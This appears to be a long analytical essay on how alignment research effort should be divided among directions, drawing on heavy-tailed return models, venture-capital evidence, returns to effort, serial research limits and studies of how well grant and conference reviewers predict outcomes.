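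The infinite-mean theorem still says something about the shape of the outcomes when there is a ceiling. Chen and colleagues cap each Pareto value and show that a more even split keeps its advantage at levels well below the cap. (Their version requires every direction to have some effort in both splits, but the same reasoning covers a single full bet against two half bets, at levels up to half the cap.)

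With α = 0.5 and values capped at 1,000 times the minimum, a single full bet has a 5.0 per cent chance of exceeding 400 times the minimum, and two half bets have at least a 6.9 per cent chance. But the full bet has a 3.2 per cent chance of reaching the cap, whereas the half bets reach it only if both directions do, which has a 0.1 per cent chance. The averages are equal, so the even split's higher chance of moderately high totals is offset by its lower chance of totals near the cap. An organisation would therefore choose the half bets if it needed a total of 400 times the minimum, and the full bet if it needed a total near the cap.

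### The dispute among start-up investors

Chen and colleagues suggest that their theorem explains why venture-capital firms, which are not obviously averse to risk, hold shares in so many start-ups. Peter Thiel, who made about $1.1 billion from an early half-million-dollar investment in Facebook, would disagree with holding so many. He argues that an investor should hold only seven or eight companies, each of which looks capable of returning ten times the money, and that investing in any company that could not be the one huge winner wastes capital.

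Abe Othman, a researcher at AngelList, a platform for investing in individual start-ups, drew the opposite conclusion from the same kind of skew. In *Startup Growth and Venture Returns* (2019), he analysed thousands of deals from the platform's first seven years of syndicated investing. He advised investors at the seed stage, when a company may be little more than two people and a slide deck, to invest in every credible deal. His simulations of ten-year periods suggested that fewer than 10 per cent of investors would beat this policy, even if they had some skill at picking.

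Othman's argument depends on returns having an infinite mean. In an interview, Kauffman Fellows' *Venture Returns With Abe Othman of AngelList* (2019), he reports that this is true of seed investments once the companies are a little over five years old, and says that picking more companies at random then raises the expected return. Strictly, the expected return is already infinite with one company, but adding companies raises the chance of exceeding any given return, as in the theorem above. In practice, he claims, a selective investor whose judgement is even slightly imperfect will eventually miss a winner so large that it outweighs everything gained by avoiding bad companies.

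Othman concedes that the hard part is deciding which deals are credible. The analysis used seed deals on AngelList that had already made money, and an investor cannot identify those in advance. He says breadth keeps its advantage even if 90 per cent of the pool is losing investments. But someone still has to define the pool, and he expects people who are good at that to make a lot of money. An alignment funder who wanted to support every credible direction would likewise have to decide which directions are credible.

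A second analysis weakens the infinite-mean premise. Othman (2020), in *What AngelList Data Says About Power-Law Returns In Venture Capital*, examined 1,808 investments made before a company's third major funding round. Among those that made money, returns fitted a power law with a tail index of about 1.3 (reported as a density exponent of 2.3), which implies a finite mean. A lognormal distribution fitted well up to about ten times the original investment but made the best observed return, over 100 times, almost impossible. *Venture Capital Portfolio Construction and the Main Factors Impacting the Optimal Strategy* (2023) adopts an index of about 1.05 after considering several larger data sets, including one of over 27,000 investments. It also criticises the power law for allowing unlimited returns, when the highest returns in the industry over two decades ranged from 50 to 1,000 times the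 investment. Any upper limit on returns makes the mean finite.

Othman then tested something close to Thiel's advice. He simulated managers who each picked 10 of the 1,808 companies at random and compared them with an equal investment in all 1,808. The broad portfolio beat 66 per cent of the managers before fees and 74 per cent after fees on both sides. When he replaced the real profits with draws from the fitted power law, the figures rose to 73 and 78 per cent, so the skew alone could produce the pattern. The most common result for a manager was a small profit, well below the whole market's return, because most sets of ten contained no outsized winner. The best of 50,000 random portfolios typically returned about 19 times the money invested.

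Before fees, managers who pick at random earn the market return on average, since every company is equally likely to appear in a portfolio. The broad portfolio still beats most of them because a few very lucky managers pull the average far above the typical result. These percentages therefore don't prove that breadth earns more on average. Similarly, in the first example, an even split over the ten directions beats eight of the ten single bets and ties with a ninth, although the averages are equal. A field that wants to reduce the probability of catastrophe should care about the average, even though a manager whose career depends on beating the market should care about the typical result.

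Thiel would reject the assumption that managers pick at random. He advises investors to choose companies they have good reason to believe in. If they can do this even moderately well, a small portfolio drawn from a finite-mean distribution will beat the market on average. Both men accept that a few companies earn most of the money, so their dispute is mostly about investors' skill.

### Evidence on investors' skill

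*Do Venture Capitalists Beat Random Allocation?* (Knicker, Bouchaud and Benzaquen, 2026) tests this assumption with data on 8,249 investors and some 26,500 start-ups. It compares each investor's real portfolio with 1,000 imaginary ones, in which every deal is replaced with a random one from the same year, industry and region. If investors could recognise future winners, the real portfolios should contain more very high results than the imaginary ones.

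Among portfolios that grew at least fivefold on average, the distributions for real investors and random pickers were statistically indistinguishable. The best-performing investors did no better than would be expected of the luckiest among an equal number of random pickers. The only sign of skill was that the share of portfolios in which no company raised further money was about 2 percentage points lower than under random choice.

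The measure of success is crude, however. Knicker and colleagues had no data on what the companies were worth, so they divided the money a start-up raised in its next round by the money it raised in the current one. A start-up that raised nothing within three years counted as zero, even if it had become profitable and no longer needed investors. Their comparison also doesn't measure skill at choosing the right industry or year, since the imaginary portfolios copy those choices. A similar test in alignment would measure whether a funder can pick the best debate project, but not whether the funder was right to fund debate. They also cite earlier studies in which some funds performed well repeatedly, which suggests that skill may exist but is difficult to separate from luck.

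*The Truth About Check Sizing* (Othman, 2025), a later AngelList study, is closer to the question of dividing effort because it looks at how much investors put into each deal. Across more than 15,000 seed investments, it found that those smaller than the investor's usual amount did better, and it found no consistent skill in deciding how much to invest. The smaller investments may have done better partly because the most sought-after companies can limit how much each investor puts in, so the result does not prove that small investments are better in themselves. It does suggest that these investors were not reliably putting the most money into the best companies.

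Othman's advice may also have changed since 2019, because AngelList lists an article of his from September 2026 titled *The Impossibility of "Indexing" Seed*.

Together, this evidence casts doubt on Thiel's confidence in selection for the typical venture investor, though it doesn't rule out that a few people have the skill he describes. It applies less to alignment researchers, who can run experiments on a direction before committing to it. Even Thiel's concentrated approach involves seven or eight companies, and nothing in the venture debate supports putting everything into one.

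### Unequal directions and divided effort

The calculations above assume that directions are identical draws, but an organisation usually knows something that distinguishes them, and even a little knowledge can change the best split. If values add up and one direction has a higher expected value per unit of effort than the rest, a risk-neutral organisation should put everything into it. The infinite-mean theorem also becomes less general when the directions have different tail indices. Chen and colleagues prove that evening out the split helps if the heavier-tailed directions started with the smaller shares. When they simulated the reverse case, with α = 0.15 for the direction with the larger share and α = 0.75 for the other, evening out the split did not seem to raise the chance of exceeding a given level for all levels.

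A more serious problem is that dividing effort may ruin each research direction. An investor who buys a tenth as many shares in a start-up hardly affects the company, because other investors supply the rest of its money. But a research direction that gets a tenth of the staff may achieve much less than a tenth as much.

This matters most when only the best result counts. Ten directions at full effort had an expected best of 12.6 under the Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, against 3.0 for one. If a fixed budget gives each of the ten a tenth of the effort and value is proportional to effort, the expected best falls to 1.26, well below the 3.0 expected from a single direction at full effort. Ten directions do better than one only if each keeps more than 24 per cent of its full value on a tenth of the effort. Under the exponential distribution with the same mean, each would have to keep more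 than 34 per cent, so the heavier tail lowers the threshold. With two directions on half the effort each, the threshold is two thirds of the full value under either distribution. A direction produces no value if its share of the budget is below its minimum scale, however heavy the tail.

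## How returns to effort decide between focus and spread

An organisation that can estimate what each direction is worth still has to decide how far to favour the one with the highest estimate. The answer depends on how fast a direction's value grows as people join it. Suppose direction i yields

wᵢ · f(eᵢ),

where eᵢ is the effort it receives, f is a curve that all the directions share, and wᵢ is its estimated worth, an average that already allows for the chance of failure. The values add up, and the organisation has a fixed amount of effort to divide.

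### Diminishing returns

Under diminishing returns, each extra researcher adds less than the one before, so the best split makes the last researcher equally valuable in every direction that has any staff. If one more person on debate would add more than the last person on control does, moving someone from control to debate raises the total. At the best split, wᵢ · f′(eᵢ) is therefore the same for every direction that receives effort, where f′ is the slope of f.

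Under logarithmic returns, every doubling of effort adds the same amount of value. The slope of log e is 1/e, so w/e has to be equal everywhere, which means that

effort is proportional to w.

Under power returns, f(e) = e^γ with γ between 0 and 1, and doubling the effort multiplies the value by 2^γ. The slope is γ · e^(γ−1). Setting w · γ · e^(γ−1) equal across directions gives

effort is proportional to w^(1/(1−γ)).

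At γ = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so a direction worth twice as much as another gets four times the effort. The rule approaches the logarithmic one as γ falls towards 0, and the leading direction gets nearly all the effort as γ rises towards 1.

The table applies these rules to four directions estimated to be worth 8, 2, 1 and 1. The last two columns show the share of the best possible total that an organisation loses if it ignores the rule.

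| Returns | Effort on the 8 | Effort on the 2 | Effort on each 1 | Loss if everything goes to the 8 | Loss if all four get equal effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 67% | 17% | 8% | – | – |
| γ = 0.3 | 81% | 11% | 4% | 14% | 15% |
| γ = 0.5 | 91% | 6% | 1% | 4% | 28% |
| γ = 0.8 | 99.9% | 0.1% | under 0.01% | 0.02% | 51% |

(Percentage losses mean nothing for the logarithmic curve, which falls to minus infinity as effort falls to zero. For the same reason the logarithmic rule never abandons a direction completely, however poor it is, and nobody should take that part of it literally.)

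Skewed estimates therefore lead to heavy but incomplete concentration, even for someone who has no taste for risk. Still, the table shows that a single bet does almost as well as the best split. At γ = 0.5 the best split yields 8.37 units and the single bet yields 8, so an organisation that skips the calculation and backs the direction with the highest estimate loses very little. Equal shares yield only 6. These results assume that the direction with an estimate of 8 really is worth four times as much as the next one.

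If returns to effort are logarithmic and the prizes are equal, a researcher who is 80 per cent sure which project matters should give that project 80 per cent of their hours. Some people infer that the researcher should work on nothing else, by analogy with a puzzle about guessing digits. If 80 per cent of the digits in a random sequence are 1 and the rest are 0, the best policy is to guess 1 every time. But each correct guess is worth as much as the last one, whereas the thousandth hour on a project usually adds less than the first.

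This suggests dividing effort, as a rule of thumb, according to the probability that each direction is the best. The rule works only if the directions would be worth similar amounts if they turned out to be the best. Suppose one direction has a 90 per cent chance of being the best and would then be worth 10, while another has a 10 per cent chance and would then be worth 90. If each is otherwise worthless, both have an expected value of 9 and should get the same effort.

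### Increasing returns and minimum scale

If γ is above 1, each extra researcher adds more than the one before, and the whole budget should go to the most valuable direction. At γ = 2, for example, half the effort produces a quarter of the value, so splitting the budget evenly between two equally good directions halves the total.

A minimum scale can have the same effect even when returns diminish above it. Suppose a direction yields nothing until it has five people, then follows the γ = 0.5 curve. With the same four worths, a second direction is worth starting only if five people are less than about 22 per cent of the staff, so the organisation needs at least 23 people. With 15 people, it does best to put everyone on the most valuable direction. With 40, the best split is 35 and 5. If the second direction were worth as much as the first, ten people would be enough to pursue both. The case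 for a single direction depends on how large the minimum scale is relative to the organisation, and on how much more the best direction is worth than the others.

In practice, returns probably increase for the first few people working on a direction and diminish after that. While two directions are both still at the stage of increasing returns, moving people from one to the other would raise the total return, so an organisation does better to finish building one team before starting the next.

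### Effort that other groups supply

When other groups are already working on the same directions and returns are logarithmic in the total number of people on each, the field's total for each direction should be proportional to its worth. A newcomer should therefore join the directions that are furthest below their proportional share.

Suppose an organisation with 12 staff joins a field of 108 people working on four directions worth 8, 2, 1 and 1, which have 80, 10, 10 and 8 people respectively. The ideal split of all 120 people is 80, 20, 10 and 10, so the newcomer should put ten people on the second direction and two on the fourth. If the first direction had only 20 people and the others were unchanged, all 12 should join the first.

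In both cases the organisation puts most of its staff on one direction, but in the first case that direction is not the most valuable one. People who argue for concentrated bets tend to conflate the two cases. The direction that will produce most of the field's value may already have so many people working on it that one more would add almost nothing.

### The dispute over variance

Hendrycks and Woodside warned in 2022 that a field fails if it backs only its favourite direction and that direction fails. A commenter replied that their comparison with finance was mistaken. Investors accept a lower expected return in exchange for less variance, but people working on AI safety want the largest expected reduction in the probability of catastrophe, so they have no reason to give up any of that reduction for a steadier result. According to the commenter, a field should ask where each person is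 most productive and how the value of another person changes as a direction grows. The commenter expected returns to increase at first, since research is very hard to do entirely alone, and then diminish, but found it unclear where a field as small as AI safety would reach the turning point.

The commenter is right about variance, for the reason given earlier under finite means. But concentration can also lower the average. In the earlier example of a hundred researchers and two rival methods, splitting them evenly gave the better chance of success because a second fifty people would have added nothing to the favoured method. Hendrycks and Woodside's advice is correct in that case because of diminishing returns, not because it avoids risk.

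Hendrycks and Woodside argued that the harm from neglecting a problem often grows faster than the time spent neglecting it. If the harm rises with the square of the time, one gap of ten years does twice as much harm as two gaps of five, so regular attention to several problems does less harm than catching up later. They also argued that the safety community had put a very large share of its resources into reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, and had left few people to study deep learning more broadly. The first researchers to move to deep learning more broadly would probably have contributed more than the last ones to stay in reinforcement learning. But this is a single case, which they chose after seeing how AI had developed, so it can't show how fast returns usually fall.

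The commenter also gave an argument for concentration that doesn't depend on attitudes to risk. Alignment work may reduce the danger only once it is fully mature, and getting it there may be very hard. In that case, the field should put all its effort into the path most likely to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

That conclusion also depends on how many directions the field has enough people to complete. Suppose 600 researchers face several rival methods, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of being sound. If a method takes 400 people to mature, they can complete only one, and the chance of success is 30 per cent. If it takes 150, they can complete four, and the chance is 76 per cent. If work is useless until it matures, that is a reason to finish what the field starts, but it is a reason to make a single bet only when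 the field has too few people to finish two. The commenter still leaned towards a diverse portfolio because researchers learn from trying several things, but called the matter "definitely not obvious".

### Work that more people cannot speed up

So far, we have counted ten people working for one year as the same amount of effort as one person working for ten years. Nate Soares, a researcher at MIRI, argues that the two are very different in alignment. He distinguishes work that many people can do at once from serial work, in which each step has to wait for the one before.

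His illustration assumes that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be done in parallel, in five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. (He thinks 1,800 people over ten years is more realistic, with a tenth of them doing the work correctly half the time.) The other 100 person-years consist of four pieces that take 25 years each. Four people can work on these in parallel, but adding more people won't make them finish sooner. If AGI is 26 years away, anything that brings it two years closer leaves only 24 years, too few to finish these pieces, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of parallel work.

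Soares used the example to criticise safety researchers who also speed up AI development, but it applies to dividing effort too. Adding staff to the serial part doesn't help after the fourth person, so returns flatten early. That part needs an early start and people who stay with it. This favours concentration for an individual, because someone who changes direction every few years never completes a 25-year piece of work. But an organisation with a hundred staff has reason to spread them, because the serial part needs only four and the rest are more useful elsewhere.

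People disagree about how much alignment work is serial. Soares puts theoretical work at the serial end, and in the worst case expects it to need a new generation of researchers who grew up with a half-finished version of the theory. Observing how current models behave is at the other end, because many people can do it at the same time. One critic pointed out that Soares's historical examples come from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial, and that engineering often speeds up greatly when more people join, as it does in wartime. Defenders of Soares's view answer that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because nobody knows how to solve it even in principle, and that large teams will be useful once someone works out a framework.

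The forum question *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* assumes for the sake of discussion that the hardest parts of alignment are theoretical and asks for ways to divide them up. With a good way to do this, returns to added effort would level off later and larger teams would make sense.

Trammell (2026) makes a related argument about research in general in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A factory with twice the labour and equipment can make at least twice as many goods by repeating the same process, but a second team that repeats the first team's research produces almost nothing of value. More researchers therefore help only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results. The tools available at any moment also limit how many people a project can absorb.

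Such a limit can lead a concentrated organisation to diversify as it grows. Suppose again that four directions are worth 8, 2, 1 and 1, and that value is proportional to effort up to 40 people per direction and then stops rising. An organisation of 30 should put everyone on the direction worth 8. An organisation of 100 should put 40 people on that direction, 40 on the one worth 2, and the remaining 20 on one of those worth 1.

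AI researchers make this more pressing, because their numbers could grow much faster than anyone can shorten a chain of experiments. Trammell expects them to be easier to coordinate than people, since they can start with identical knowledge and share code and results directly. But copies of one model also have highly correlated biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr. An organisation with plenty of AI labour would then gain little by adding copies to its favourite direction, and more by finding other directions for them to work on or adding other kinds of researcher.

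### Visions that do not combine

Soares has also argued that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack". In his view, people with an original vision of how to solve the problem mostly pursue separate paths, and one person's work does little to shorten another's path. He illustrated this with a deliberately crude model in which every vision would succeed after 30 years of separate study. In that model, adding a tenth visionary starts a tenth 30-year project but doesn't produce a solution any sooner.

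Several people replied that it is wrong to assume every vision would take 30 years. Some may succeed much sooner, and nobody knows in advance which ones, so pursuing many gives a good chance that at least one finishes early. One person added that pursuing many visions might still be right even if researchers could combine their efforts on a few.

The disagreement is more about how much the required times vary than about their average. If each vision takes exactly 30 years, ten of them will produce nothing in the first ten years. If the times are independent and follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 30 years, a single vision has a 28 per cent chance of finishing within ten years, and the chance that at least one of ten does so is 96 per cent. That figure is too optimistic for alignment, because the distribution allows some visions to finish almost immediately. If every vision instead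 needs eight years plus an exponentially distributed extra time averaging 22 years, the chance for one falls to 9 per cent, but the chance that at least one of ten finishes is still 60 per cent.

Another participant in the discussion said that a heavy tail rewards breadth, but that Soares's point would still hold if every bet needed a minimum time before it could pay off. Making more bets raises the chance of finding a fast one, but no bet can pay off before its minimum time.

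Others disputed that a vision either succeeds or fails. One held that any rigorous approach improves the odds somewhat if AI companies use it, and that with little time left, researchers should strengthen existing visions and persuade companies to adopt them. This view would make work on one vision useful well before 30 years, and it favours fewer, better-developed directions. It fits methods that companies can add to current models, such as monitoring, much better than it fits a theory of minds that is useless until complete.

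### What staffing reveals about minimum scale

Most organisations can't staff even one alignment direction if each needs hundreds of people before it yields anything, but many can staff several if each needs only three or four. The best available evidence on how many people a direction needs is Arb Research's estimates of how many full-time staff work on each one, together with the number of outputs, mostly papers and posts, that the survey lists for each.

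| Direction | Estimated staff | Outputs listed for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperstition (how stories about AI in training data shape models) | 1–10 | 4 |
| AI control | 5–50 | 22 |
| Emergent misalignment (why training on one narrow bad behaviour can make a model misbehave broadly) | 10–50 | 17 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 | 3 |
| Sparse coding | 50–100 | 44 |
| Reverse engineering of models | 100–200 | 33 |

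Directions with at most a few dozen people can clearly produce research. Emergent misalignment was new, and the reviewers say it quickly led to a stream of exciting work. The groups they name for it include Truthful AI, which had about three staff in a rough September 2025 count of safety organisations. Output also does not rise in proportion to staff across the table, which is consistent with diminishing returns. But reverse engineering a model may take more work per paper than testing how a model behaves, and some papers appear under several headings, so we can't estimate γ from the table.

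The staff estimates are too imprecise to locate a threshold. The range for control spans a factor of ten, and its lower end is probably too low, since the same count included about ten people at Redwood Research alone, which specialises in control. If control needed 30 people to be useful, these figures would not show whether it had them.

More than half of the 70 organisations in that count had five staff or fewer. They hardly have a choice between one direction and several, because a team of five can't staff two directions if each needs even three people. The count included about 620 people at active organisations, but it mostly covered organisations that present themselves as working on AI safety. Arb Research estimated more than 500 people for iterative alignment alone, which shows how much the total depends on who is included.

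Headcounts also include many people whose work affects alignment only indirectly. *PSA*, a post by two people who work on AI safety but not on alignment, argues that little research is unarguably trying to work out how to align superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people. They concede that where to draw the line is debatable. If they are right, the directions aimed at the hardest version of the problem may be closest to their minimum scale, and moving a few people into them could matter more than the field's overall size suggests.

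None of these figures measures how much effort a direction needs before it starts to lower the risk of catastrophe. A few people can demonstrate an effect in a paper, but it may take hundreds to make a method reliable enough for a company to use on every model it releases. Trammell notes that researchers have barely studied how far research can be divided. Trammell proposes giving growing numbers of AI agents one well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far they get in a fixed time. The same experiment with an alignment problem would show where extra researchers begin to duplicate one another's work, although someone would still have to judge how much the results were worth.

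## Whether the best directions can be recognised in advance

Concentrating on the direction with the highest estimated value helps only if its actual value is also high. Foresight is the correlation, r, between the values estimated in advance and the values the directions turn out to have. It ranges from 0 for guesswork to 1 for perfect knowledge.

### What foresight is worth

Suppose there are 20 directions whose values follow a lognormal distribution with σ = 1.5, which is within the range found for inventions. An organisation scores every direction, the scores have a correlation of r with the logarithm of true value, and the organisation picks the direction with the highest score. If the median direction is worth 1, the expected value of the pick is approximately

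exp(rσm + σ²(1 − r² + r²s²)/2).

Here m ≈ 1.87 is the average of the highest of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution, and s ≈ 0.53 is the standard deviation of that highest draw. The term rσm is the gain from selection. The other term reflects the organisation's remaining uncertainty about its pick, which raises the expected value because a lognormal value can exceed expectations by much more than it can fall short of them.

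The last three columns of the table assume diminishing returns with γ = 0.5, so doubling the effort on a direction multiplies its value by about 1.4. They also assume that the 20 scores are spaced as they would be on average. Losses are relative to the best possible split, and all figures are approximate.

| Foresight r | Expected value of the top-rated direction | Its share of effort in the best split | Loss if it gets everything | Loss if all 20 get equal effort |
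|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 | 5% | 78% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 4.0 | 8% | 71% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 6.6 | 19% | 56% | 8% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 33% | 42% | 19% |
| 0.7 | 15 | 48% | 31% | 31% |
| 1 | 24 | 66% | 19% | 45% |

At r = 0 the organisation gets the average value of 3.1. Even modest foresight helps a lot, since at r = 0.3 the top-rated direction is worth about twice the average. But under these returns that direction should still get only a fifth of the effort, and an organisation that gives it everything gets less than half the value it could have had. Until r reaches about 0.7, betting everything on the top-rated direction does worse than ignoring the scores and dividing effort equally.

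Few organisations can staff 20 directions. At r = 0.3, one with enough people for four teams would still do about 59 per cent better by backing the four top-rated directions equally than by backing only the top-rated one. The advantage falls to 22 per cent at r = 0.7 and 4 per cent with perfect foresight. But if value were proportional to effort, the single bet would do better on average with any foresight above zero.

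Foresight is more valuable when the tail is heavier. At r = 0.7, the top-rated direction is worth 1.8 times the average when σ = 0.5 and 4.8 times the average when σ = 1.5. As with random draws, the expected value of the pick depends on occasional very large results. At r = 0.3, the typical pick is worth about 2.3, while the expected value is 6.6.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

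An organisation's highest estimate of a research direction's value tends to be too high even when none of its estimates is biased. Every estimate contains some error, so a direction can come top because it is good or because the organisation happened to overrate it, and usually both are partly true. Decision analysts call the resulting disappointment the optimizer's curse.

Suppose, in the model, that each estimate of a direction's log-value is the true figure plus an independent, normally distributed error. If the correlation r between estimated and true log-values is 0.7, the direction with the highest of the 20 estimates appears to be worth about 55 times the median direction, but its true value is typically about 7 times the median, and 15 times on average. On the logarithmic scale, only a fraction r² of the apparent advantage is real, which is 49 per cent at r = 0.7 and 9 per cent at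 r = 0.3.

The remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average by that fraction. If all the estimates are equally reliable, shrinking them leaves their order unchanged but affects how much effort each direction should get. At r = 0.7 and γ = 0.5, an organisation that didn't shrink its estimates would put about 82 per cent of its effort into the top-rated direction, when 48 per cent would be best. The optimizer's curse therefore leads organisations to concentrate their effort too much even when the direction they rate highest is the best one.

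If some estimates are less reliable than others, the ranking can change too. Suppose an organisation estimates a well-studied direction at 7.4 times the median, with r = 0.8, and a speculative one at 20 times the median, with r = 0.4. After shrinking, their expected values are about 5.4 and 4.2. The speculative direction looked better mainly because nobody knew enough about it to rule out a very high value. This is a hazard in alignment, where the most ambitious directions often have the fewest experiments behind them.

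### Errors with a heavier tail than the values

In this model, the errors in log-value follow a normal distribution, so very large errors are rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that selection can fail almost completely when very large errors are more common. The paper studies reward models, which score an AI system's answers during training, but its result applies to any estimate that is the sum of a true value V and an independent error X.

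Suppose a funder considers only directions whose estimated value, the true value V plus an error X, exceeds some bar. If X has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, then as the bar rises, the average true value of the directions that clear it eventually falls back to the average of all directions. Extreme estimates then come almost entirely from extreme errors, so choosing the directions with the highest estimates is barely better than choosing at random. If the tail of X is instead thinner than any exponential and V has no upper limit, the average true value of the directions that clear the bar grows without limit as the bar rises.

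An invented example shows how a stricter standard can make selection worse. Of 1,000 directions, 10 are worth 10 units each and the other 990 are worth 1 each, so the average is 1.09. The funder rates most directions correctly but overrates a random 20 by 50 units each, because flawed arguments make them look like complete solutions. If the funder requires a rating of at least 10, about 30 directions qualify, and they are worth 4.0 on average. Raising the minimum to 50 leaves only the 20 overrated directions, which are worth 1.09 on average, the same as a random pick.

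The theorem doesn't show that this happens in alignment, because it describes the limit as the selection threshold rises indefinitely, and picking the best of 20 is much milder selection. It also assumes that errors are independent of true value, which Kwa and colleagues say seems not to hold in practice for reward models. If true values have a heavier tail than errors, a very high estimate is good evidence of a very high value. Nobody has measured the errors in people's estimates of alignment directions, but the ceiling on a direction's value limits how heavy the tail of true values can be, while a mistaken assumption about AI systems can make an estimate wrong by a factor of a thousand. An exceptionally high estimate is therefore a reason to find the argument behind it and check that argument separately before committing most of an organisation's staff.

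Kwa and colleagues point out that capping a reward model's scores prevents the failure. A funder could cap ratings too, but the cap would also hide any genuinely exceptional direction.

### What grant scores predict

The largest body of evidence on foresight in science comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose panels of scientists score grant applications. The NIH converts these scores into percentiles, where lower is better. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a review of how agencies choose projects, describes an analysis of about 130,000 funded grants. Grants with scores one standard deviation worse had 15 per cent fewer citations, 19 per cent fewer high-impact publications and 14 per cent fewer follow-up patents.

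That analysis compared grants from the same panel and year and allowed for each applicant's past publications, past grants and institution. The panels therefore knew something about the projects beyond what was in the applicants' CVs. They were also best at predicting the most important outcomes. Grants with a percentile near 0 produced about 0.05 more papers in the most cited 0.1 per cent than those near 10, a difference as large as the average number of such papers per grant. This is the most encouraging result for concentrated bets, because it suggests that experts can sometimes recognise exceptional work in advance.

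In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data and reached a much less favourable conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, because applications with worse scores now rarely get funding. Among these, the percentile explained about 1 per cent of the variation in citations. If you randomly picked one grant from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, the more cited grant would have the better percentile about 54 per cent of the time. Grants with a percentile of 2 or better performed noticeably better than the rest, but 17 per cent of those with a percentile of 0 produced no citations at all.

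The two analyses are compatible. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* suggests that panels can pick out the top 2 per cent of applications and the weak ones, but can hardly rank those in between. It adds that the top 2 per cent may do well partly because scientists who are already well known attract more citations.

### Why studies of funded grants understate foresight

The reanalysis found an r² of 0.0078, or a correlation of about 0.09. At that correlation, the best-rated of 20 directions would be worth about 3.9, compared with 3.1 for a random choice. But the correlation probably underestimates how much the panels knew.

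Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, explain why studies of funded grants can understate how well review scores predict results. Among 39,337 applications from 2007 and 2008, the NIH funded 17 per cent, and 97 per cent of those had scores in the top 30 percentiles. Researchers who study only funded grants never see how the others would have turned out. Lindner and Nakamura compare this with the psychologist Thorndike's test for trainee pilots. Its scores had a correlation of 0.64 with success in training, but the correlation fell to 0.18 once the school admitted only the best-scoring 13 per cent. The test hadn't become worse, but the remaining trainees had similar scores, so other differences between them mattered more.

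NIH staff also weaken the link between scores and results by acting on the reviews. They negotiate changes to a project before funding it, so an applicant may fix the weakness that caused a poor score. And about 15 per cent of funded applications would not have received money if the NIH had followed the scores alone. (Lindner and Nakamura worked at the NIH office that manages these reviews, although their statistical point holds regardless.)

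The 0.09 is a correlation with raw citation counts, which a few very successful grants dominate, whereas the selection model uses logarithms. With σ = 1.5, it corresponds to about 0.17 on the logarithmic scale. If the same relationship held over the whole range of applications, a correlation of 0.17 within the top fifth would correspond to about 0.35 overall. With this rough correction, the top-rated of 20 directions would be worth about 7.

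Which figure is more relevant depends on the choice an organisation faces. If it is considering every idea anyone has proposed, the corrected figure is closer. If it has already dismissed the weak proposals and is choosing among 20 credible directions, it is like an NIH panel ranking the top fifth, and the uncorrected figure is a better guide. The argument for concentrated bets concerns the second choice.

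Ruling out weak proposals is valuable in itself. Suppose an organisation could reliably tell only whether a direction was in the better or worse half. Picking at random from the better half would raise the expected value of its pick from 3.1 to 5.7, nearly as much as with r = 0.3. But it would have no reason to prefer any one direction in that half, so it would have a stronger case for a shortlist than for a single bet.

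### How far reviewers agree

Peer review at machine-learning conferences is closer to alignment in subject, although reviewers there judge finished papers, which is easier than judging plans. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment at the 2021 NeurIPS conference in which two committees independently reviewed the same random tenth of submissions. The committees disagreed on 23.0 per cent of the 882 papers analysed, compared with the 35.1 per cent expected from random decisions at the same acceptance rate. One committee would have rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

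The two committees agreed least when choosing the top papers. One chose 29 of the duplicated papers for special presentation and the other chose 25, but they agreed on only 3. Beygelzimer and colleagues concluded that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions. They noted that these choices may be more subjective than quality scores, since they also depend on whether a paper would interest a broad audience. Even so, an organisation that wants only the single best direction is making the kind of choice on which these committees agreed least.

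The two committees' average scores had a correlation of 0.586. If their errors were independent and equally large, the correlation between either committee's scores and the papers' true quality could not exceed the square root of 0.586, about 0.77. This limit assumes that everything the committees agreed about was correct, so their foresight was probably lower.

A similar experiment from 2014 allowed a check against later citations. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, found that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores, after they had corrected for some reviewers being stricter than others, was opinion that other reviewers did not share. Among 414 accepted papers, the scores had a correlation of only 0.051 with the logarithm of citations seven years later, with a standard error of 0.049. They also traced 680 rejected papers, and among these, better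 scores did go with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. (The figure for accepted papers suffers from the same restricted range as the NIH data.)

More recent data don't suggest that reviewers have become better judges. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) used public reviews to estimate how often two separate committees would have disagreed at ICLR, another machine-learning conference, between 2017 and 2025. The rate of disagreement showed no reliable trend, and differences in quality between papers accounted for 38 to 58 per cent of the variation in scores, depending on the year. Huang describes the work as exploratory. It also counts agreement that reviewers reach during discussion as a sign of quality, which makes the process look more consistent than it is.

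### Can experts or language models predict results?

Researchers have begun testing whether people and language models can predict the results of experiments. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) uses a simple version of the problem. The forecaster reads descriptions of two research ideas with the same goal, such as two methods for getting a model to break its safety rules, and predicts which one will do better on a set of benchmarks. The test has 1,585 pairs whose results are known. For comparison, groups of five experts in natural language processing predicted the results for 45 difficult pairs, spending over 45 minutes on each.

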